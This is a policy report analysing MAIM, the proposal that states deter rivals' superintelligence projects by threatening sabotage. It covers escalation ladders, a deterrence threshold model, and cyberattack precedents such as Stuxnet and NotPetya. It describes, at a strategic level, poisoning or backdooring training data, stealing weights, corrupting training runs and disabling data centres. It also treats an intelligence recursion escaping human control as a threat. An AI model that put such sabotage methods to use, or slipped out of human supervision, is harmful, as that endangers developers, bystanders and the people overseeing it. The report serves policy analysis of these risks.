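# Can Threats of Sabotage Deter a Rival's AI Project? Cyberattack, Weight Theft, Data Contamination and the Problem of Credibility

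## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping rival states from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state warns the others that it will sabotage any project that bids for dominance through AI, and each holds back because it expects its own bid to be sabotaged. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). The main rivals it considers are the United States and China. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating attack in return.

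### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

The case for these threats starts from a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone, itself included, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to object whichever outcome they think is more likely.

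The fear of domination comes mostly from weapons research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than others could respond, and might undo nuclear deterrence altogether. In the podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggests that AI could make the oceans transparent and so reveal nuclear submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, or produce a breakthrough in missile defence. Any of these would weaken a country's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, and Hendrycks and Khoja remark that American promises would not reassure Russia.

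A rival might also have little time to catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the likeliest route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, while a company with an AI that does research well could run 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. In theory, that is 50,000 times the labour. The real gain would be smaller, since experiments need computing time as well as researchers, but even a small fraction of that increase could turn a lead of months into a lasting one. An intelligence recursion is also the process most likely to escape human control, because people would be supervising very little of it. For that reason, Hendrycks and Khoja add, even allies would have grounds for alarm.

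It is debatable how well founded the fear of domination is. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, because a state can cut its launch systems off from outside networks and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would invite their launch. The danger also depends on the size of the gap between rivals rather than on a fixed threshold, so China would probably not end up at the mercy of the United States if it stayed only slightly behind. The fear still matters for MAIM, because a government that expects to lose its independence has a motive for sabotage even if it is mistaken.

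### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of responses from mild and hidden to severe and open. MAIM's ladder begins with espionage, in which intelligence services find out how far a rival's project has come and where it is weak. Hendrycks did not expect China to find this hard. He thought a single undisclosed software flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would expose nearly everything going on inside the leading American AI companies. Espionage does not stop a project by itself, and states already spy on each other's technology.

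The next rung of the ladder is covert sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe insiders who tamper with the training data, chip production or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and hackers who degrade the training, preferably in ways that the victim attributes to ordinary engineering trouble. The ladder has no separate rung for stealing the weights. The victim of a theft keeps its own copy and can carry on. Theft narrows the gap between the two, which may relieve the fear that drives sabotage, but it does not halt the victim's project. Hendrycks and Khoja mention disruption and theft together as things that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might hope for before it turned to preventive war.

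In an overt cyberattack, the attacker no longer tries to hide the damage. Hendrycks gives the example of disabling the power plant beside a data centre, which would stop the computing. He wanted the United States to prepare such attacks because they would make physical strikes "needless". Physical strikes are still the next step in escalation, and would use missiles, drones or explosives against data centres and the infrastructure around them. The step after that is wider hostilities, which would target things the rival values beyond AI.

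Delaney gives a grimmer list, drawn partly from the original paper and partly from his own thinking. It includes assassinating leading AI researchers, launching tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to create an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across a continent. He considers the severe measures far less likely than the mild ones.

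*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for a state to climb the escalation ladder slowly instead of starting with the measure most likely to work. A slow climb gives the other side chances to back down. The attacker also does not know in advance whether mild measures will suffice, so it has to try them to learn whether it needs harsh ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that when talks have failed to make clear what a state will not tolerate, an early and limited attack does so. They also want the ladder to endanger as few people as possible, which is why the proposal includes building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance", the later Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities.

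### What there is to sabotage

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes data and a great many chips. Developers collect and filter text, code, images and other material, then feed it to a model whose weights start as random numbers. The model predicts a piece of the data, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips work in step to repeat this cycle for weeks or months. The developers then train the model further on tasks and feedback, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant or an agent. MIRI notes that capabilities can still rise considerably at this stage, in ways the developers do not entirely foresee.

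In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The developer may finish the training run on schedule but have a model it cannot trust.

Other attacks target the training run itself, by corrupting the calculation or crashing the machines. How much they delay a project depends on checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save at intervals. After a crash, the engineers reload the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. After a quiet corruption, they must first notice the problem, then return to a checkpoint saved before it began. The delay is roughly the training time since the last sound checkpoint, plus the time needed to find and repair the fault. MIRI expects that developers would catch most interference before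 the run is over, because they watch a model's performance closely during training, and would therefore lose some progress but not the whole project.

Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. A spy who copies them can run the model, given enough chips. Checkpoints, the versions saved during training, are also worth stealing, since a late one is nearly the finished model.

An attacker could also target the data centre itself. A large one needs a great deal of power, and constant cooling to remove the heat from its chips. Cutting off either one stops the work, but chips that survive can start again when the supply returns. Destroying the chips delays the owner longer, because it must buy new ones through a supply chain that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could block for months or years. Even then, the weights survive if there is a copy at another site.

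An attack on a data centre's power, cooling or buildings could also interrupt an intelligence recursion after the training run had ended, when it would be too late to poison the data for that run. The recursion would still need a lot of computing, because every copy of the AI researcher needs chips to run on.

### The terms of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the research institute RAND, distinguishes this from compelling, which means forcing someone to act. MAIM involves both, since a state might warn a rival government against starting an intelligence recursion, which is deterrence, or attack to make it shut down one already under way, which is compelling. A government that is compelled in this way has to give up something it already has, perhaps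 in plain view.

MIRI explains most of the other terms through a military example, the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. The red line, the act meant to trigger a response, is the start of a large-scale attack. Washington leaves its exact response open, a policy it calls strategic ambiguity, but it could include military intervention and severe economic harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the intelligence recursion as MAIM's red line. People disagree about whether anyone could recognise it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with MAD, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

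A state deters by denial when it convinces a rival that an act will fail, and by punishment when it threatens harm beyond that failure. The distinction goes back to 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography. For example, weapons that help Taiwan repel an invasion would deter China by denial, while sanctions that leave China worse off even after a successful invasion would deter it by punishment. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial because the attacks target only the AI project, but wider hostilities are punishment. Citing earlier research on deterrence, MIRI reports that credible denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate. But denial is a weak deterrent unless it nearly guarantees failure, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can do that.

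MAD, by contrast, deters only by threatening punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference in reply to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, sabotaging a project that looks like an imminent threat. The victim does not need to know who did it, because the fear of sabotage from an unknown source can be enough to deter.

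To make a threat work, a state needs capability, the means to carry it out, and will, the readiness to do so despite the harm to itself. It also needs credibility, the degree to which the threatened state believes it has both. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, uses a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* to show how credibility differs from capability. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks past the London police, who leave him alone. He carries nitroglycerin in his coat and keeps one hand on the detonator. He explains that the means alone do not protect him, and that he is safe because the police believe he would blow himself up. *What Deters and Why* applies the same lesson to states, arguing that a deterrer's preparations matter only if they affect the perceptions of the state considering the act. Cyberweapons cannot deter a rival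 that doesn't know about them, but they may no longer work once revealed, because the rival can fix the vulnerabilities they exploit.

The last term is assurance, which is a promise to the other side that it will not be harmed if it complies. The other side must believe the promise. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, explains that a threat needs an assurance because people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave better. In the Taiwan case, an assurance might be a promise not to recognise the island as independent so long as China does not attack. In MAIM, it would be a promise to leave alone the data centres of a state that stays clear of the red line.

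### A prediction and a recommendation

Delaney separates two claims in the proposal. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that states will behave as the proposal describes, and that no state will therefore develop superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people try to get rivals to advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other, because this is the safest likely course.

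In March 2025, Hendrycks told an interviewer that his prediction described where the world might be later, once more decision-makers took very powerful AI seriously. He said he was not claiming that China was already discussing anything of the sort. The absence of open threats at that time is therefore weak evidence against his prediction, though it also leaves the prediction based on reasoning about incentives, without an observed case to support it.

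The recommendation includes familiar arms-control measures, such as talks about red lines, inspections of data centres and an escalation ladder that both sides understand, but its advice on security is unusual. Hendrycks opposed an effort to secure American AI companies against foreign intelligence services, which he thought would take many years, damage competitiveness and make relations less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against hardening projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. A state that followed this advice would deliberately leave some of its most valuable projects open to attack and trust its rivals to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime that they can better verify.

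One can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. An American official who expected Chinese sabotage might conclude that the United States should fortify its data centres, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation. Delaney lists these same policies for people who would rather the United States won the race. He thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

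### The argument in premises

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the threatening state. First, China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence. Second, China therefore sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first step a probability of about 70%, and the second and third about 60% each, assuming the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these gives roughly 25% for the whole prediction. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely.

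His chain includes an actual act of sabotage. Deterrence in the strict sense succeeds when the rival considers the threat and stops its project before any attack takes place. For that to happen, the following conditions would have to hold.

1. The threatening state can see the dangerous project in time. It has to recognise an intelligence recursion, or whatever other red line it has drawn, while an attack can still change the outcome.
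2. Sabotage can stop the project, or at least delay it long enough for the threatening state to catch up, negotiate or strike again.
3. Fortification cannot prevent this. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that, in the near term, defending against every kind of attack would cost a project too much time and effort for it to stay competitive.
4. The threatening state would act, knowing that the victim might retaliate and that the conflict might spread.
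5. The rival believes all this. A bluff would serve as well while it lasted, though a rival with good engineers and good spies can check much of the list for itself.
6. The rival therefore holds back, provided that it would rather give up the project than risk the attack, and that it trusts the other side to leave it alone if it does.

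## When a threat of sabotage gives a rival reason to stop

A government whose AI project is under threat of sabotage can stop, or it can continue and hope to finish. Which looks better depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed and how bad each outcome would be. The model below combines these factors. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not as estimates.

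### The threshold for stopping

The model has five quantities:

- V is the gain from finishing the project.
- C is what the state must still spend to finish it.
- L is any loss from sabotage beyond the loss of the project, such as damage to the national power grid.
- R is the loss the state suffers if another state gets there first.
- q is the chance, as the threatened government sees it, that sabotage comes and succeeds.

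For simplicity, another state always gets there first if this one does not finish. A state that stops therefore saves C but suffers R. A state that carries on spends C whatever happens. With probability 1 − q it finishes and gains V, and with probability q it suffers both L and R. On average, carrying on is worth (1 − q)V − q(L + R) − C, while stopping is worth −R. The threat deters the state when stopping is worth more, which is when

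q > (V + R − C) / (V + R + L).

The threatening state has to detect the project in time, be willing to attack, and attack effectively, so q is the product of three probabilities. If each is 0.9, given that the earlier conditions are met, q is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The table gives the value q must exceed when V is 1 and C is 0.1, and how high each of the three probabilities would have to be if they were equal.

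| Extra loss from sabotage (L) | Loss if another state is first (R) | q must exceed | Detection, will and effectiveness must each exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

When only the project is at stake, sabotage must be more than 90% likely to succeed to deter the state. The state spends a tenth of the prize's value for a chance at all of it, so continuing is worthwhile whenever that chance is better than one in ten. A threatening state that is 90% reliable at each of its three tasks would not deter it. If sabotage also brings an extra loss as large as the prize, the threshold drops to 45%. It rises back to 63% if the state also fears the other side's success, because stopping no longer keeps it safe. Assurance could lower R, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2025–26) examines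 a version of this in which the United States tries to convince adversaries that it would not trample them.

The cost C covers only future spending, so it shrinks as the project advances. If L and R are zero and the remaining spending equals half the value of the prize, a q above 0.5 is enough to deter. When the remaining spending is only a hundredth of the prize's value, q must exceed 0.99. A threat against the project alone is therefore weakest just before the project succeeds. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller discusses how to deter attacks on AI projects in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He observes that poor odds will not put off an attacker if trying is cheap. The same is true of a developer who has already paid for most of the work.

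The basic logic is much older than the debate about AI. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described an aggressor who weighs the value of the objective, the loss each possible response by the defender would inflict, the probability of each response, and the chance of winning the objective despite that response. Deterrence by denial lowers the chance of winning, which here means raising q, and deterrence by punishment raises the loss L.

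In a RAND model of the AI race, states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits of being first against the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. The simpler illustration here follows only one state's decision and takes the other's behaviour as a fixed probability, so it can show what a threat has to achieve but not how the two sides would adapt to each other.

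### The objection that a state may as well try

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in a March 2025 commentary that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that halting development has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, since the state loses its programme either way.

In the model, this is the case where L is zero. A state that stops loses the prize and suffers R. A state that carries on and is sabotaged suffers the same losses plus only the C it has spent, and it had a chance of winning. The threshold is then 1 − C/(V + R), so if C is tiny, successful sabotage has to be almost certain for the threat to deter. A larger R brings the threshold still closer to certainty, so the governments most afraid of losing the race are the hardest to deter in this way.

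Deterrence usually gives a state a reason to comply, because complying lets it keep something it would lose by defying the threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear stand-off. In the stand-off, an attacker has a probability π of disarming its enemy, suffers damage D if it fails, and bears a loss I either way. A first strike is justified only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With π at 0.5 and I at 0.1, the prize must exceed 1.2 if D is 1, and 10.2 if D is 10, so greater damage makes striking less attractive. A state that waits survives the nuclear stand-off, but in the paper's model of the AI race waiting does not provide that safety, whether or not the winner keeps control of its system.

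A later essay by Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. If so, the threat gives a government a reason to speed up, since it could escape both the sabotage and any punishment by moving quickly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. They think tying the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, would steer the rival towards less dangerous ones. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, leaving less for research. If it fortified its project while ignoring talks and limited attacks, it would reveal hostile intentions, and other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

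The point about safer methods is the best answer to the RAND objection because it challenges the assumption that stopping means losing everything. Wildeford and Delaney likewise describe the American choice as one between risking war and conceding only some AI development. Suppose the AI work a state could keep by staying short of the red line is worth 0.3, and the finished project is worth 1. With L and R at zero, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.60 if sabotage would destroy the permitted work too, but just to about 0.86 if it would hit only the forbidden work. An attack precise enough to spare ordinary AI research is easier to justify but gives the rival less reason to hold back.

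The reply also depends on separating permitted work from forbidden work, which MIRI doubts is possible. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. A red line that reliably kept states away from a recursion might therefore have to cover general progress at the frontier. The permitted work would then be worth much less than 0.3, and the RAND objection would regain most of its force.

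The argument about expense is weaker, because protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. With L and R at zero and the three probabilities at 0.9, carrying on is worth about 0.17. If the state doubled its remaining costs to 0.2 but reduced the effectiveness of attacks from 0.9 to 0.5, carrying on would be worth about 0.4. Protection slows a rival only if it is expensive relative to the safety it provides. In that case the threat would still help to slow the rival, which is all that Hendrycks and Khoja claim at this point, but slowing a rival is less than deterring it.

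A rival's intentions are also hard to infer from fortification. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure as part of a strategy of restraint, in which both countries promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Mueller notes that most protective measures give their owner little offensive power. A rival that wanted only to be safe might therefore fortify in much the same way as one that wanted to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja do consider a narrower case, in which a state keeps fortifying after refusing inspections and ignoring warnings. Even then, the refusals would be better evidence of its aims than the fortification.

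Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in practice, they do not believe a state would bid for dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a robust response. This is a claim about deterrence proper, but it relies on further escalation, which is a larger L in the model, to make the bid not worthwhile.

### MIRI's seven conditions

The threshold calculation takes a good deal for granted, such as that the rival knows what would provoke an attack. David Abecassis, in the essay that MIRI published in April 2025, sets out a fuller list of conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr:

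1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. The threatening state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

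Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor. By the time AI systems can carry out an intelligence recursion, very little separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage. A government could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. AI's contribution to AI research grows gradually, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that the research has become fully autonomous.

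On capability, Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it, partly because hardware spread over many sites is hard to disable all at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies in an imagined AI race. In the exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on at a slower pace. He had not seen an exercise in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He notes that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers and players assumed about sabotage,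 so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what attacks can do.

He is less pessimistic about will. An escalation ladder lets a state prove its determination gradually, until the rival takes it seriously. Early attacks could therefore help deter the rival even if they did little damage, because they would raise its estimate of q for the next attack.

Abecassis sees the responsiveness condition as a point in MAIM's favour. It requires only that the rival's leaders take consequences into account, not that they be perfectly rational. Governments are often averse to risk, and one might give up a project that would probably fail even if the average result favoured continuing. In the model with L and R at zero and q at 0.73, continuing is worth 0.17 on average, but nearly three times in four the state spends its money and gets nothing, so a cautious government could reasonably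 stop.

But a cautious government has reason to stop only if stopping is safe. If it expects to lose its independence when it falls behind, it faces a grave risk whatever it does, and even a small chance of winning may look like its best protection. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 to show that strategic desperation can lead a state into a disastrous war. Abecassis adds that domestic pressure, ambition or fear could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. If private companies are developing the AI, a government might also hesitate to restrain them for fear of spoiling its own chance of winning.

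### From denial to punishment

If sabotage only delays the project, the threshold calculation above overstates how well the threat deters, because it assumes that successful sabotage deprives the state of the project's whole value. Suppose the state still finishes, but late enough to lose 30% of the value, and nobody overtakes it in the meantime. With V at 1 and C at 0.1, carrying on is worth 0.9 without sabotage and 0.6 if sabotage is certain. Stopping is worth 0, so no value of q is high enough to deter the state.

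An additional loss L can make up the difference. If q is 0.73, L has to exceed about 0.93 to deter a state that would suffer only this delay, but only about 0.23 if the sabotage would destroy the project for good. The less of the prize sabotage can take away, the more additional harm the threatener has to threaten. Abecassis similarly concludes that merely delaying a rival on its way to world dominance is unlikely to deter it, so MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks on assets unrelated to AI, or on general hostilities.

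Delaying a project can sometimes work as well as stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart, so a six-month setback could put the leader behind. Repeated sabotage could also hold a project back indefinitely, if the attacker could get in again each time. But both sides suffered sabotage in the tabletop exercises, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect mutual deterrence to slow both sides down. If both lose about the same amount of time, the leader keeps its lead and most of its reason to continue.

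In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes taking something by force from hurting someone until they give it up, which helps explain how threats of denial differ from threats of punishment. Force can succeed even if the victim doesn't understand the attacker's aims. For example, a data centre without power stops computing no matter what its owner believes. Hurting works only if the victim chooses to comply, so the victim has to know what the attacker wants and expect the pain to end if it complies. A state that cannot stop a rival's project by force therefore depends much more on the rival understanding and believing it.

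Punishment can deter even when it is unlikely. The table shows that if L is ten times the prize and R is zero, a q of just over 0.08 is enough. Mueller argues that nuclear threats can deter even when their use is in doubt, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. He adds that threats are less credible when carrying them out would harm the state making them. If the threatening state adds a punishment as large as the prize, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.45. But if the rival thinks that the harsher attack would also provoke a war, it might put the chance that the state is willing to launch it at 0.5 instead of 0.9. With detection and effectiveness still at 0.9, q falls to about 0.41, which is below the threshold, so the harsher threat also fails to deter.

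Retaliation can add to the pressure to escalate. The leader in the AI race might threaten to answer sabotage by damaging the follower's own AI sector. Mueller thinks this would often be too weak, since a state that is losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". To deter the sabotage, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable than the follower's AI programme. Both governments would then be threatening targets outside AI, because damage to AI projects alone was not enough to change the other's mind.

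Abecassis proposes to avoid this problem by drawing the red line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Outsiders can monitor factories and large data centres more easily than the use of AI inside a research laboratory. Under the model, an earlier line should also deter better, because the state would still have most of its spending ahead of it. If C is 0.5 and both L and R are zero, the threat deters at any q above 0.5, without any punishment beyond the loss of the project. A state that feared losing the race would be harder to deter, and the threshold would rise to 0.75 if R were 1.

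*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence and openly threaten to enforce the ban. It allows limited military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, once diplomacy has failed. The paper includes this option partly to deal with governments that regard superintelligence as beneficial and therefore place a high value on finishing. It also says that force should stop once the threat is gone, which would limit L but give the target a reason to comply. As Abecassis acknowledges, an early red line has a large drawback, since the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

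## Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres

A cyberattack is the mildest step on MAIM's escalation ladder that can interrupt a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising project. To replace a missile strike, a cyberattack has to take effect before the project succeeds and delay it enough to matter. It should also spare the hospitals and banks that may depend on the same data centre or power grid. The best-known cyber operations of the past twenty years did not meet all three conditions.

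### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly enters a system that someone else designed and turns it against its owner. This costs less than war and is less likely to start one, but it is hard to do. The attacker has to find weaknesses, exploit them unnoticed, gain control of the right part of the system, and keep that control until the damage is done. Discovery usually ends the operation, because the owner can delete the malicious software and repair the weakness.

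Maschmeyer measures such operations by three qualities:

- Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effects, counting from the start of preparation.
- Intensity combines the severity of the damage to each target with the number of targets.
- Control is the attacker's command over the system it has entered and over the effects it causes there.

Improving an attack's speed, power or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and the victim is more likely to notice them. Hackers who want to do more damage need deeper or wider access, which also raises the risk of discovery. Attacks that are both fast and powerful therefore tend to fail or hit the wrong targets, while fast and well-controlled attacks do too little damage to matter. An attacker who wants both power and control has to work at what Maschmeyer calls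 "a glacial pace". He allows for exceptions when hackers are unusually skilled and unusually lucky.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations in Russia's conflict with Ukraine, a case he chose because conditions favoured the attacker. Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, many Ukrainian factories used Russian technology, and the group behind four of the operations had seven years to improve its methods. He found that the trade-off limited the attacks even under these conditions.

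Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the theory's verdict of limited usefulness leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that the trade-off applies wherever an operation relies on secret exploitation, and that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. This is a problem for MAIM, since few goals could be more important or urgent than stopping a rival's superintelligence.

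The conclusion is weaker for a state with better hackers and more money, which can improve on all three qualities because the trade-off only applies when other things are equal. It may also be weaker in a close technological race. Maschmeyer judges an operation's usefulness by whether it advances a state's political goals or shifts the balance of power. A delay of a few weeks rarely does either in a long territorial conflict, but it might in such a race.

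### Stuxnet

The nearest precedent for secretly sabotaging a rival's strategic technology is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The *New York Times* reported that it was a joint American and Israeli project. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors or bombs. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors and hid this from the operators.

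Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop. It also required exceptional intelligence about its target. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that its makers apparently knew details of the plant's control equipment that international inspectors did not. The control systems had no internet connection, so the software probably travelled on a removable drive, perhaps carried in by an unwitting employee. Albright and colleagues think it could have taken months to arrive.

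The attackers seem to have limited the damage to stay hidden. An early version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The later version changed the motor speeds for less than an hour at a time, with about 27 days between attacks.

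MIRI, arguing that sabotage would only slow an AI project, says that Stuxnet probably affected just 11% of the centrifuges it could have. That is about right as a share of the whole Natanz plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which is 11.5% of the peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges given by Albright and colleagues. But the visible trouble was concentrated in one section with 2,952 machines, and if all the broken ones were there, that section lost about a third. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) notes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so outsiders don't know how many centrifuges it could have reached. The 11% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the damage to Natanz as a whole, but not of the share of reachable centrifuges that Stuxnet affected.

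The loss was also smaller than it sounds, because Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway. Officials close to the international inspectors told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in a year, or roughly 870 machines at the plant's peak. Stuxnet may have added about a year's worth of ordinary breakages in a few months. The plant's design let staff replace broken machines quickly, and its output of enriched uranium rose during the same period, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

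Hundreds of replacement centrifuges arrived even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Daily Alert (2011). The newspaper Dawn reported that the Institute for Science and International Security had concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed the plant's expansion, but did not stop the programme or even delay the accumulation of enriched uranium. By October 2011, one measure of the plant's efficiency, the amount of product it obtained from its uranium feed, was back to about its pre-attack level, according to the institute's figures (2011).

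A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond Natanz. Its makers had spent years preparing the operation and still partly lost control of it, although it did little damage outside Iran.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that turning a software flaw into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. He also found that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning that a state fears the consequences of open force. This fits the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, where a government would turn to hacking because bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres might start a war.

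Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to the Hertie School's announcement of a talk by him. The attack alone is therefore a poor measure of what persistent sabotage could achieve. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* likewise argues that the exceptional story of Stuxnet still shapes how people judge the strategic importance of all other such operations.

### Spillover and access prepared in advance

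NotPetya was a far more destructive and less controlled attack. In June 2017, hackers hid malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses. The American and British governments identified the hackers as Russian military personnel. The malware spread by itself between computers and made them unusable. It soon reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. *Wired* later published a White House estimate that the damage exceeded $10 billion.

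An AI company uses much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so an attack that spread like this could halt its work along with that of many bystanders, some perhaps in the attacker's own country. The halt might also be brief. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. That took a heroic effort, but a leading AI developer at risk of losing a strategic race would presumably make a similar one.

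Another way to avoid the trade-off is to prepare long before a crisis. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict.

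Such an operation is still slow by Maschmeyer's definition, which counts preparation time. But MAIM depends on how quickly a state can attack once it sees that a rival has crossed the red line. Hendrycks has said that an intelligence recursion would probably take months. A state that waited until the red line was crossed to start preparing might finish too late, but one that already had access might need only days.

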